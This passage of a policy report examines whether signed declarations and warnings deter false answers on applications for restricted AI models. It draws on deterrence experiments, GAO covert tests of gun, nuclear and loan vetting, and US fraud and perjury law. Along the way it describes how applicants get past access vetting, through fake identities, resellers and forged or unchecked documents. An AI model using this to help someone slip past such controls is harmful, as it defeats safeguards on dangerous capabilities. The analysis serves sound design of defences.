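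The same Danish taxpayer could report wages accurately and leave out a cash job. A warning is therefore unnecessary for facts that an outsider will confirm anyway, such as a company registration number. It can make a difference where the applicant is the only source, as when a firm says it has run background checks on its freelancers. An even better option is to have somebody else report the fact. For example, the firm's screening company could send the results directly to the AI provider.

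### Warnings about checks and warnings about penalties

Two experiments with benefit claimants compared warnings with other messages. Prima, Feeny and colleagues (2020), in *Threats, Pledges, and Asset Misreporting*, ran a game with 599 people in 26 Indonesian villages, most of whom already received government benefits. Each person opened an envelope of cards picturing things they "owned", such as motorcycles and goats, and listed them on a form like the one the government uses for welfare applications. In each session, the person who listed the fewest items won 500,000 rupiah (about $35), 25 times the ordinary fee for the task.

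On the plain form, 28% of people left out at least one item. With a signed honesty pledge, 26% did. Among participants warned that staff would check two desks in every ten and that anyone caught would lose the 20,000 rupiah fee, 20% left something out. With both the pledge and the warning, 25% did. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.184). The warning had a clearer effect on big lies, cutting the share of people who hid half or more of their items by more than half compared with the plain form.

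The warning in this game threatened people with a one-in-five chance of losing 20,000 rupiah, an average loss of only 4,000 rupiah (about 28 cents). But the threat was real, because staff visibly checked two desks after the first round. The warned group was 30% men, against 14% in the group with the plain form, and men cheated at almost twice the rate of women, so the raw figures may understate the warning's effect. Every warning included both a check and a penalty, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

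Hauser, Greene and DeCelles (2025), in *Catch me if you can*, tested separate messages on a US state's unemployment website. Claimants had to say each week whether they had worked, and those in the test group who said no saw a pop-up before they could finish. Across 9,833 claimants, the pop-ups made no significant difference on average. But among claims that a computer model had scored in the top fifth of its 1-to-100 scale for fraud risk, 7.1% of people who saw a pop-up admitted to earnings, compared with 3.5% of those who didn't.

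The published coefficients give the effect of each message on these high-risk claims:

| Message | Rise in the share admitting earnings |
|---|---|
| Misreporting may affect other unemployed people | 9.2 points |
| Nearly everyone in your county reports accurately | 5.6 points |
| We verify your employment and earnings | 5.2 points |
| Fraud means repayment and substantial penalties | 2.5 points |
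| A reminder of the rule | 0.9 points, possibly chance |

The message about checks did about twice as well at eliciting admissions as the one about penalties, but the researchers call this comparison exploratory, and the margins of error are wide enough that the two could be equally good. The message about checks also mentioned the state's right to recover overpayments, so it wasn't purely about detection. Nobody compared the admissions with audited earnings. Still, the large effect of mentioning other unemployed people gives some support for telling applicants which people a false answer could hurt.

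Only a small minority of claimants had anything to admit, so the effect on them was hidden in the average across all claimants. A test of a warning on an AI access form would have the same problem, because most applicants are presumably honest.

### Job applicants

Job applicants resemble people seeking access more closely than taxpayers do, because they want something from a gatekeeper and flattering answers help them get it. Many employers use personality tests with questions such as whether the applicant always finishes work on time. Researchers disagree about how many applicants fake their answers. *Applicant Reactions to Warnings Against Faking* cites research that classified roughly half of applicants as fakers, as well as earlier arguments that faking is rare.

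Across the early experiments, warnings lowered scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. An applicant in the middle of the warned group would therefore have ranked around the 41st percentile of the unwarned group.

The experiments distinguish warnings that the employer can detect faking from warnings about the consequences of being caught. One comparison of three types of warning found an effect for the type that combined both. The usual advice to employers is therefore to say that they can identify faking and will disqualify anyone who does it. This fits the rule that the deterrent to lying is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. An applicant warned only about the penalty may assume that nobody checks, and one warned only about checks may assume that there is no penalty. *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and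 colleagues, 2025) sorts warnings more finely, by whether they act on a person's ability, opportunity or motivation to fake.

A lower score isn't necessarily more truthful, though. Across three studies, *Warning Against Faking* found that a warning may lower the scores of people motivated to look good, but that the expected causal chain did not fully explain the drop. Some people may understate their traits instead of describing them accurately. Similarly, a cautious firm filling in an access form might stop claiming a control that it really has. The claims on an access form are at least matters of fact, such as whether a certificate exists, which a reviewer can check far more easily than whether somebody is conscientious.

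### Why the chance of being caught matters more

In the rule V > c + p × F, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but criminologists mostly find that people respond more to the chance. Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the evidence for deterrence through certainty, mainly the certainty of being caught, is much more consistent than the evidence for deterrence through severity. Becker discussed this pattern in 1968 and showed that in his model it implies that offenders like taking risks.

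Part of the explanation may be that a printed penalty is only a small part of what a person loses. Suppose the consultant's penalty of $20,000 consists of $15,000 in lost clients and $5,000 in legal costs. If the company doubles the legal costs, the expected cost of lying rises from $1,500 to only $1,750, still less than the $2,000 that access is worth. Doubling the chance of being caught raises it to $2,500, because detection also brings the loss of clients. (The split between clients and legal costs is invented, like the other figures in the example.)

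A severe penalty also depends on several people acting in turn. If the company discovers 5% of lies, acts on half of those, and takes a tenth of the cases it acts on to court, the chance of a court penalty is 0.25%. A threatened penalty of $100,000 then gives an applicant who lies an expected loss of only $250. A larger threat may lower the chance further, since a company may hesitate to ruin a small customer over one false answer on a form.

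Insurance law has an old and similarly severe rule, under which a policyholder who lies in a claim forfeits all of it, including the honest part. Courts have praised the rule because they believe its harshness deters fraud. In *The Forfeiture Rule and Deterrence*, Richards says that nobody has produced empirical evidence of this, and argues from modern deterrence theory that the rule is at best a weak deterrent. OpenAI's clause making every false answer a material breach has a similar logic, and there is just as little evidence about whether it deters anyone.

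### Threats that nobody carries out

A warning can work for a while even if the company does nothing to back it up, but only until applicants find that out. Suppose an applicant thinks it equally likely that the company catches one lie in five or that it never checks at all, and so estimates the chance of being caught at 10%. Each lie that goes unpunished makes it more likely that the company never checks. The estimate falls to 4.9% after five unpunished lies and 1.9% after ten. The consultant in the earlier example who had signed a declaration would lie if the chance fell below 4%, which happens after the seventh unpunished lie.

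Few consultants would apply often enough to discover that a threatened penalty is never enforced. Account resellers apply for a living, and they can quickly learn this by telling each other what happened when they lied. Honest applicants have no reason to collect this information. An empty threat may therefore lose its force first among the people it was meant to deter, while still worrying honest applicants.

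There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens. The weaker long-run effects in the tax studies fit the explanation, but they may also occur because people forget the letter.

Publishing enforcement figures can make a threat credible, but true figures can also reassure people. One of the pop-ups that Kettle and colleagues tested in Guatemala said that 5,060 taxpayers had faced legal proceedings in early 2014, and it had no effect. The trial started with 715,190 taxpayers, so anyone who compared the two numbers would have put the odds of proceedings below 1%. But when Uruguay's tax authority told firms how likely an audit was, the firms lowered their estimate of the risk and still evaded less tax. They may have responded to being singled out, as the Austrian households perhaps did.

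An AI company is probably safer describing a few real cases than publishing how often it checks applicants. A statement such as "In March we ended one firm's access because its testing certificate was false" shows that the company checks, without revealing how often.

### Which warnings an AI company can make good on

None of these experiments tested people whom the authority could not reach. The taxpayers, claimants and homeowners all dealt with an organisation that knew their names and could take money from them or refuse to pay it. The results are therefore useful for predicting how a consultant in Ohio would respond to a warning, but they are almost no help with a criminal using an invented identity in another country. We can only reason about how the criminal would respond, and the answer depends on what each sentence in the warning threatens.

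| Warning on the form | Who has reason to believe it |
|---|---|
| We will confirm your certificate with its issuer before we decide | Everyone, wherever they live |
| We ask a random one in five approved firms for their staff screening records | Real firms, if the company does it |
| If an answer is false, we will end your access and refuse new applications from you and your organisation | People applying under their own names |
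| We may sue you or refer the matter to prosecutors | People with money, a career or a home within reach of the courts |
| You sign under penalty of perjury | People who don't know whether the law applies to a private form |

The first warning is the only one that works the same way on a foreign state's employee and a local consultant, because the consequence is a failed application, which needs no court. A ban frightens someone with a reputation under one name, but it means little to someone who can return under another, like the operator in the chikungunya case.

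The threat of a lawsuit seems worth keeping for insiders at real security firms. A specific, accurate warning about the legal consequences would probably work better than a vague one. Which laws a company can truthfully name is a legal question. The perjury warning looks like a poor choice for a private form. If it has no legal force, a dishonest applicant with a lawyer will know the company is bluffing and may suspect the other warnings are bluffs too.

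A warning that deters only minor liars can still help the company find serious ones. Suppose 210 applicants file false forms, of whom 200 exaggerate their controls and 10 have criminal aims. If a warning persuades half of the exaggerators to tell the truth and none of the criminals, 110 false forms remain. An investigator who picks a false form at random then has a 1 in 11 chance of finding a criminal, up from 1 in 21. These numbers are hypothetical, but criminals will make up a larger share of the false forms whenever a warning deters a greater proportion of exaggerators than of criminals.

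To avoid scaring off honest applicants, a company can tell them they may correct an error without penalty if they report it before the company finds it. The offer would also give applicants who exaggerated a way to back down, much as the unemployment website gave claimants another chance to admit their earnings.

The warning for the background-check question could be two sentences beside the tick box: "We ask one in five approved organisations, chosen at random, for these records. If you cannot produce them, we will end your access that day." It would probably work best if it appeared only after the applicant claimed that everyone had passed, as the pop-ups did. A company that doesn't intend to ask for the records should leave the warning out.

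## False declarations for guns, radioactive material and public money

Most people in the experiments on oaths and warnings stood to gain a few dollars or a somewhat lower tax bill. Applicants for restricted AI models want something more valuable and sometimes more dangerous. US government agencies have long records of people signing declarations to get things like that, including guns, radioactive material, emergency loans and defence contracts. These records cover what the agencies checked, how many false statements they found and what they did next. They aren't experiments, because no agency gave a random half of its applicants a form without a declaration.

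Some of the evidence comes from covert tests, in which an investigator applies under a fictitious identity to see whether the checks work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran most of the tests discussed here. These tests do not show whether signing a declaration deters real criminals, because the investigators did not risk prison when they signed.

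### Guns

Anyone who buys a gun from a licensed US dealer must fill in Form 4473, which asks about criminal convictions, drug use and other facts that would bar the sale. The buyer certifies that the answers are true, beneath a warning that a false statement is a felony. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Almost immediately after the buyer signs, the dealer contacts the FBI, which searches three national databases for a record that matches the buyer.

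In fiscal year 2017, the FBI handled 8.6 million of these checks and denied 112,090 sales, according to GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018). The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) sent about 12,700 of the denials to its field offices for investigation. By June 2018, federal prosecutors had taken up 12, about one for every 9,300 denials.

The numbers have barely changed since. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) lists 116,587 denials in 2023, of which 9,009 went to ATF's field offices. By the end of that year, prosecutors had indicted 14 people and convicted five, three for making a false statement to buy a gun and two for possessing one illegally. Some cases from 2023 will have reached court later, but probably too few to raise the prosecution rate much.

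Based on the 2023 figures, a denied buyer had about a 0.012% chance of being indicted by the end of the year. Even for someone who would pay $1 million to avoid prosecution, that is an expected loss of about $120. Few buyers know these odds, though, and some presumably believe the printed warning.

Officials told GAO there were few cases partly because prosecuting a denied buyer can take considerable effort and may do little for public safety compared with other gun cases. State prosecutors also found it hard to prove that buyers knew the law barred them. ATF's field offices generally refer cases to prosecutors only when there are aggravating circumstances, such as a violent felony. The authorities would probably be just as reluctant to pursue a rejected applicant referred by an AI company, since the lie failed and nobody was hurt.

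A government that wants to prosecute more of these cases can do so. Officials in 10 of the 13 states that run all of their own checks told GAO that they did not investigate or prosecute denials. The other three states investigated a high proportion of denials, and one of them reported about 1,900 referrals for prosecution in 2017 and about 470 convictions, far more than the federal government managed for most of the country. Simply comparing denial rates wouldn't settle whether fewer people lie on the form in that state, because states also differ in their gun laws and the quality of their records.

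A denial doesn't prove that the buyer lied, either. In 2023 the FBI received 22,615 challenges from people who thought it had wrongly denied them. By the end of the year it had overturned 6,263 denials, upheld 12,406 and left the rest unresolved, so it reversed about a third of those it decided. The most common reason for a reversal was that fingerprints showed the buyer was not the person in the criminal record. People with a good case are the most likely to challenge a denial, so the error rate across all denials must be lower than a third. Other buyers may not have realised that their record disqualified them. An AI company that treated every failed check as a lie would also wrongly accuse some applicants, and would have fewer fingerprints with which to correct its mistakes.

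The check also misses some lies, because the databases contain convictions but rarely show whether a buyer uses illegal drugs or is buying the gun for someone else. Hunter Biden, the son of the former president, bought a revolver in 2018, and a jury convicted him in 2024 of lying about his drug use on the form. His father later pardoned him. A "straw buyer", who has a clean record and buys a gun for someone barred from buying one, resembles a person who registers an AI account to sell it.

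If the FBI hasn't reached a decision after three business days, federal law lets the dealer hand over the gun. In 2023 the FBI sent ATF 3,139 denials in which the buyer might already have had the weapon, and ATF had to work out which guns to retrieve. An AI company can close an account much more easily than an agent can recover a gun, but it can't take back an exploit the customer has already copied.

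GAO also asked ATF to look at warning notices, which some field offices send to denied buyers instead of pursuing a prosecution. ATF considered requiring all its offices to send them but concluded that the costs would outweigh the benefits. It chose instead to share the names of denied buyers with state intelligence centres. Tax authorities have changed behaviour cheaply with letters, so this looks like a missed chance to find out whether a letter would keep denied buyers from trying again.

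### Radioactive material

Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and construction firms use it in gauges that measure moisture in soil. Someone could also use it in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radiation with ordinary explosives. In the US, anyone who wants to own it needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state government. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. A category 3 quantity can permanently injure somebody who handles it for several hours.

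In 2007, GAO reported that its investigators had obtained a genuine NRC licence in about four weeks for a company that existed only on paper. According to *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, an NRC examiner asked the applicant to certify that it would bring its machines back to its office before moving them to a new construction site, which the examiner described as a standard security precaution. The investigators certified this, although the company had no office, and the NRC approved the licence four days after their last correction to the application. The NRC had given its examiners 12 screening criteria, such as searching the internet for the company, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them.

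GAO filed an almost identical false application with a state regulator. The examiner said she would visit the company before granting a licence, as the state always did, and the investigators withdrew. Because the two applications were so similar, the planned visit is the most likely reason for the different outcomes.

The NRC suspended its licensing programme on 1 June 2007, and on 12 June it issued guidance that generally required a visit or a face-to-face meeting before a new licence, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007). In a statement responding to the test, NRC (2007) defended its priorities, saying that it had dealt with the most dangerous materials first and that the bomb GAO described would give off about as much radiation as a CAT scan. GAO, however, used the international definition, which classifies the same quantity as dangerous. AI companies can expect similar arguments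 about how much vetting a given capability deserves.

GAO tried again with three fictitious companies and described the results in *Nuclear Security* (2016). By then regulators were visiting every unknown applicant, and the visits stopped two of the three. In the third case, the official visited premises that GAO had not tried to furnish as a business, accepted the investigators' assurances and granted the licence. If the official doesn't look for evidence, a visit only gives the applicant another chance to make a declaration.

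After hearing about the test, the NRC wrote to the 37 states that issue their own licences and gave examiners more training. In 2019 it updated its guidance, which now requires regulators to visit all unknown applicants in person and ask whether they can keep the material secure.

GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a test in which two US vendors sold and shipped category 3 quantities of radioactive material to GAO's shell companies, which had used forged licences. The rules did not require vendors to confirm category 3 licences with the regulator. Careful vetting of applicants is of limited use if a seller accepts a document it hasn't checked as proof that the vetting took place. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a reseller that gives a customer restricted access after seeing a copy of an approval email.

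The NRC had planned a rule to make vendors check licences. In March 2024 its commissioners split 2–2 on the draft, so it could not go ahead, and GAO recorded no further action as of March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on security features for its paper licences, and now expects to finish it in early 2027. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012. The NRC's newest proposal, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), covers only the two most dangerous categories of material, not the one GAO bought.

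None of this shows how many real applicants have lied. The known incidents mostly suggest risks other than false applications. NRC officials told GAO of 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk radioactive material since 1990. In one of them, in 2019, police arrested a technician who had stolen three devices from an employer in Arizona and, according to a court filing, meant to release the material at a shopping mall. This could have happened even if the employer had been truthful with the regulator. An AI company that approves a security firm takes on the same risk from the firm's staff.

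Synthetic DNA suppliers have had similar trouble vetting customers. Most of those in a covert test published in 2024 filled orders that should have prompted closer scrutiny.

### Pandemic loans

In March 2020 the US Congress wanted to get money to businesses within weeks, so it let the Small Business Administration (SBA) rely heavily on what applicants said about themselves. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, banks and other lenders made about $800 billion of forgivable loans to firms that certified they needed the money to keep paying staff. Under the disaster loan programme, the SBA itself lent about $400 billion. For some of the disaster money, Congress allowed the SBA to accept a self-certification under penalty of perjury. It also barred the agency from asking for tax returns until December 2020.

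The SBA's inspector general estimated in June 2023 that the agency had paid more than $200 billion to potentially fraudulent applicants, about 17% of the total. This included $136 billion in disaster loans, roughly a third of that programme, and $64 billion in paycheck loans, or 8%. The SBA disagreed and put likely fraud at about $36 billion, or 3% of the total, because it counted only the loans that still looked fraudulent after closer review.

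These are some of the worst results on record for a signed declaration, and many applicants signed under threat of prosecution for perjury. The threat may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without it, but it clearly did not make up for the missing checks. The paycheck loans may have done better partly because lenders asked for payroll records. However, the inspector general looked for different warning signs in each programme, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

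By May 2023, investigations involving the inspector general's office had led to 1,011 indictments and 529 convictions. The government had also seized or got back nearly $30 billion, much of it returned by banks and borrowers rather than recovered through criminal cases. In 2022 Congress extended the time limit for prosecutions to ten years, so the number of convictions will have risen since May 2023.

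The SBA attributed 86% of the likely fraud to the first nine months of the pandemic, before it tightened its controls. Applicants signed declarations both before and after that change, so the tighter controls probably explain much of the drop in fraud. Some dishonest applicants may also have got their money early and not applied again.

### Health insurance for people who did not exist

People who buy health insurance through the US government's online marketplace can get a subsidy that depends on their income. They sign the application under penalty of perjury. The government estimates that it paid nearly $124 billion in these subsidies for about 19.5 million people in the 2024 plan year.

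GAO has been testing the health insurance marketplace with fictitious applicants, and published early results in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025). All four applications for 2024 succeeded. Of the 20 applicants for 2025, 18 still had subsidised coverage that September, at a cost to the government of more than $10,000 a month. GAO warns that the results can't be generalised to real enrollees, but they resemble its findings from similar tests for 2014 to 2016.

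For some of the 2024 applicants, the marketplace asked for documents to support the Social Security number, citizenship or income on the form. GAO sent none, and coverage began anyway. Someone who had planned to lie would have learned that the requests were safe to ignore. Applicants would learn the same from an AI company that asks for a certificate and then approves people who don't send one.

In many of the real cases, the person named on the application had probably not lied. GAO found at least 160,000 applications for 2024 in which an insurance agent or broker had probably made changes without permission, up from at least 30,000 the year before. The government also received about 275,000 complaints in 2024 from people who said somebody had enrolled them or switched their plan without their consent. The people who made these changes stood to gain from them and were not bound by the enrollee's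 declaration. Companies that let partners or resellers submit access requests for customers will probably face a similar problem.

GAO also found nearly 68,000 Social Security numbers that people had used to receive more than a year's worth of subsidised cover within 2024. Some of these cases may be due to typing errors or identity theft, and officials told GAO they allow several enrolments per number so that its real owner can still get insurance. The government had last assessed the programme's fraud risks in 2018.

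### Defence contractors who mark their own work

The closest match to the promises Anthropic asks of its customers, such as multi-factor authentication and control over devices, comes from the US defence industry. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since late 2020, many of them have had to score themselves and enter the result in a Pentagon database. A perfect score is 110, and the lowest possible score is −203 because some failures deduct more than one point.

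The little public data on how accurate these scores are is discouraging. The Pentagon's inspector general audited a group of contractors in 2019, when they already had to meet the requirements, and found deficiencies at all nine that it assessed, including in their use of multi-factor authentication. The auditors did not choose the nine at random, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate for contractors in general.

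MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, which came to light through a lawsuit that a whistleblower filed in January 2023. The case probably isn't typical, because people are more likely to sue over a large error than a small one.

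A firm that reports a wrong score isn't always lying. Some requirements take judgement to interpret, and a small manufacturer may honestly believe it has met one when an assessor would disagree. A firm could likewise sign Anthropic's list of controls in good faith and still fail an audit.

The Pentagon responded by adding outside assessors for the more sensitive work. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme took effect in contracts in November 2025, starting mostly with self-assessments. Under the rules, the department would begin requiring certificates from independent assessors for many contracts on 10 November 2026. It expected about 35% of the affected firms to need one eventually. About 62% handle less sensitive information and can keep assessing themselves, but a senior official at each firm has to affirm every year that it still complies.

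### Washington drops its software declaration

Civilian agencies have gone the other way. After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to have their software suppliers sign a statement that they had followed NIST's guidance on secure development. The government's cybersecurity agency then wrote a standard form and set up a central place to store the answers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

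OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, calling the process "unproven and burdensome", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), and complaining that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also argued that the policy had kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Agencies may still use the form. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that suppliers will face more uncertainty because each agency can now decide for itself.

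Calling the form "unproven" is fair, because no agency appears to have published how many suppliers signed falsely, or whether those that signed had fewer security flaws than before. But nobody showed that the form had failed either.

The complaint that the form was burdensome is more doubtful. Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* (2026) that his organisation did not find it especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's guidance. Lipner adds that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the guidance and produce the evidence in the course of its work. If so, asking for some of that evidence would have meant little extra work for good suppliers and given agencies something that a careless supplier could not provide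 just by signing.

### The records compared

| What people wanted | What they signed | What somebody checked first | What came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns (2023) | Answers on a form, with a felony warning | FBI databases | 116,587 denials, some of them mistaken | 14 indictments and 5 convictions by the end of the year |
| Radioactive material | Licence application and assurances | Mostly paperwork in 2007, site visits later | Licences for 1 of 2 fictitious firms in 2007 and 1 of 3 in 2016 | Suspended licensing, then compulsory visits |
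| Pandemic loans | Eligibility, in some cases under penalty of perjury | Very little in 2020 | $36 billion to more than $200 billion in suspected fraud | 529 convictions by May 2023, nearly $30 billion returned or seized |
| Subsidised health insurance | Application under penalty of perjury | Requests for documents from some applicants | 18 of 20 fictitious applicants still covered in September 2025 | GAO's review continues |
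| Defence contracts | A score for their own security | Little before outside assessments | Deficiencies at all nine firms in a 2019 audit | Independent certificates for more sensitive work |
| Federal software sales | Secure development practices | Supporting documents, if an agency asked | No published count | Requirement withdrawn in 2026 |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked by how honest the applicants were. GAO's results show how often a determined impostor gets through, whereas the gun denials include many people who never meant to deceive anyone. The declaration doesn't seem to have kept out people whom the checks would have let in in any of these cases, but the records wouldn't show it if it had.

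### Counting only the liars who were caught

Records of denials, indictments and convictions count people who lied and got caught, but not people who read the warning on the form and gave up. This selection problem makes the records a misleading sample. A declaration that deterred every liar would produce no recorded false statements, and neither would a useless declaration on a form that nobody checked.

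The arithmetic is simple. Suppose W people would be willing to lie, a share d of them give up because of the declaration, and the checks catch a share q of the lies that remain. Then

number caught = W × (1 − d) × q

An agency sees only the number on the left. Three quite different situations can produce the same one:

| People willing to lie | Share who give up | Lies told | Share of lies caught | Liars caught |
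|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 100 | 0% | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 900 | 0% | 900 | 10% | 90 |

The declaration works very well in the top row and has no effect in the others. In the bottom row, 810 liars also got what they applied for. The agency's annual report would show 90 in every case.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If an AI company announces random checks and catches fewer liars the next year, the announcement may have deterred liars, or the reviewers may have become careless. If it catches more, the checks may have improved while deterrence stayed the same. Covert tests can help estimate q, and randomly assigning applicants different versions of a form can help estimate d.

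The FBI has denied more than 2.2 million gun sales since November 1998, and all of those buyers had signed a form that threatened them with prison for lying. Many had made an honest mistake or matched someone else's record, but it is unlikely that all of them had, so the warning does not deter everyone. The pandemic loans show the same on a larger scale. Neither record can show how many people the warning did deter.

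### Evidence of people giving up

GAO's 2007 test shows, on a small scale, how silent deterrence would look to an agency. The investigators asked to withdraw their application when the state examiner announced a visit. Had GAO not published its report, the state would have had only a record of a withdrawn application and no reason to count it as a lie. Some applicants who abandon an AI company's process at the identity check may also have been lying, while others will have lost patience.

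In a 2016 federal survey, only about 10% of prisoners who had carried a gun during their offence had got it from a shop or another retail source, while 43% had got it on the street or from an underground market. Purchases from dealers were also uncommon in the early 1980s, before the national background check existed. The sociologists James Wright and Peter Rossi surveyed felons in ten states then and found that only about a sixth of the gun owners had bought their latest handgun in an ordinary purchase from a dealer. The background check could still explain why prisoners in the later survey avoided gun shops, but it can't explain the earlier result. Dealers' customers already had to sign the federal form in the early 1980s, which may have deterred some felons. Others may have found it quicker and cheaper to buy from a friend, and the surveys can't separate these explanations.

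Even if the form did deter them, they were still armed when they committed their crimes. Similarly, a criminal deterred by one AI company's form can go to a reseller or use a model with weaker safeguards.

The pandemic loans provide rarer evidence, because some borrowers backed out after signing. Borrowers had certified that economic uncertainty made the loan necessary. On 23 April 2020, after newspapers had reported that large restaurant chains were among the recipients, the government said that a big listed company with other ways to raise money was unlikely to be able to certify this in good faith. It gave borrowers about two weeks, later extended, to return the money without penalty, and soon afterwards promised to review every loan above $2 million. Several listed companies repaid, including Ruth's Hospitality Group, a steakhouse operator, which returned $20 million.

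The government had made a vague statement more specific, announced a check and offered a way out, and the experiments on oaths and warnings support all three steps. But embarrassment also played a part, perhaps a larger one. Shake Shack, a burger chain, had announced that it would return its $10 million a few days before the new guidance came out. The companies that returned loans were also well known, had lawyers and shareholders, and could easily find the money elsewhere. People who had invented a business to get a loan had no reputation to protect, and the offer gave them little reason to come forward.

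The best evidence that warnings change what people report still comes from randomised trials, such as the one with Quebec's insurers. No comparable trial seems to have tested the declarations for guns, radioactive material or emergency loans.

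## Turning a false declaration into legal action

A company that catches a false declaration can usually close the account the same day, and in most cases it will take no further action. The signature becomes useful when the company or a prosecutor wants more, such as money, a court order or a conviction. Most of the relevant law is American because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. No court appears to have ruled on a lie told to get access to a restricted AI model, so we have to infer how these laws would apply from other kinds of cases.

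### What the contract allows

Suppose the consultant from the earlier example signs a declaration that every freelancer has passed a background check, and the company later learns that two have not. The consultant has done nothing harmful with the model.

| What the company wants to do | Without a declaration | With a false declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend or close the special access | Yes, if its terms reserve the right | Yes, with a documented reason |
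| End the customer's other services | Only on the main agreement's own grounds | Yes, if the terms link the two |
| Claim damages | Hard, since nothing went wrong | Possible, but the loss is close to zero |
| Undo the contract from the start | Needs some other false statement that the company relied on | The signed answer is that statement |
| Recover what victims of misuse claim from it | Yes, if the customer agreed to an indemnity | The same, because the indemnity depends on misuse |

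The declaration's biggest practical effect seems to be that it puts the customer's other services at risk. Under OpenAI's cyber terms, a false answer is a material breach of both the cyber addendum and the main services agreement. A security firm that lied to get a hacking model could therefore lose the ordinary OpenAI accounts its whole staff uses. For many firms this would hurt more than anything a court was likely to order, and OpenAI could do it without going to court.

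Suing the consultant for money would probably recover little, because contract damages compensate for a loss, and a company that collected its fees and suffered no attack has lost almost nothing. A company can partly fix this with liquidated damages, a sum that both sides agree on in advance. The terms could say that a customer who gives a false answer owes $10,000 toward the cost of investigating what it did with the access. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is really a punishment. The earlier calculation assumed that signing added $10,000 to the consultant's penalty, and a clause like this is one of the few ways to add it in practice.

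Rescission means undoing a contract as if the parties had never made it. American courts generally allow it when one side agreed because of a fraudulent or material misrepresentation. Insurers use it often. If a customer hid a heart condition, the insurer cancels the policy from the start and returns the premiums, which are much smaller than the claim it avoids paying. An AI company usually owes its customer very little, so it has less to gain. It would normally have to refund at least some of the fees, while the customer could not hand back the exploits it had already written. Ending access without a refund is nearly always better for the company, though rescission might be worthwhile if it had promised something expensive, such as defending the customer against copyright claims.

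A company can also weaken a fraud claim by approving an applicant whose answers it doubts, because it must show that it relied on the false statement. A reviewer's note such as "probably untrue, approve anyway" would be damaging. A warranty claim can still succeed despite such doubts. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* (1990), New York's highest court held that a buyer who doubted the seller's figures could still enforce the warranty, because it had paid for the promise itself. Other states differ on this point.

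### Why the lie is usually not perjury or a false statement to the government

Federal perjury law covers statements made under an oath that federal law authorises. It also covers written declarations "under penalty of perjury", but only in matters where federal law requires or permits a sworn statement. No known federal law requires or permits one in an application to use a private company's AI model. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, limits perjury in much the same way.

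Another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully about something material in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years. The lie need not be told to a federal official, and courts have upheld convictions for lies told to state agencies that run federal programmes. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984) that an agency has jurisdiction when it has the power to exercise authority in a particular situation. In *United States v. Blankenship* (2004), a federal appeals court overturned convictions over false documents that private contractors had exchanged on state road projects with some federal funding. A lie that only OpenAI or Anthropic reads, about a service that no agency controls, almost certainly falls outside the statute.

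Congress has closed this kind of gap for other private businesses. One statute makes it a crime to lie to a licensed gun dealer on the federal form, and another covers false statements to federally insured banks. Congress does not appear to have passed a similar statute for applicants who lie to AI companies.

Lying on an application could have different legal consequences when the government takes part in the review, as it does for Anthropic's Specialized Access. If a federal agency has the legal power to refuse an applicant, a false answer looks more like a false statement to the agency. If the agency only gives an opinion and Anthropic decides, the defence would argue that the agency had no authority to exercise. OpenAI's cyber terms also include a government tier that approved users, including contractors, may use only to support an approved government mission. A contractor who invents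 such a mission is lying to a private company about government business. Prosecutors would have a reasonable argument, but no court has decided either question.

A company that involves an agency should say so on the form, name the agency and explain what the agency decides. The company could then truthfully warn applicants about section 1001. The warning would also help a prosecutor prove that an applicant lied "willfully", which the Justice Department has accepted since 2014 means that the person knew lying was unlawful.

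### Wire fraud and whether access is property

The federal wire fraud statute fits better. It covers schemes to obtain "money or property" through false statements sent over interstate communications, such as a web form. The victim can be a private company, and the maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that the lie must be material. The main uncertainty is whether access to an AI model counts as property.

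*Cleveland v. United States* (2000) concerned a Louisiana lawyer who had helped hide the real owners of a business applying for a video poker licence. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an unissued licence was not property in the state's hands, because the state's interest in choosing licensees was regulatory. If an applicant were prosecuted for lying to an AI company, the defence would cite this decision and argue that the company restricts its hacking models for safety, and so acts like a regulator when it chooses who may use them.

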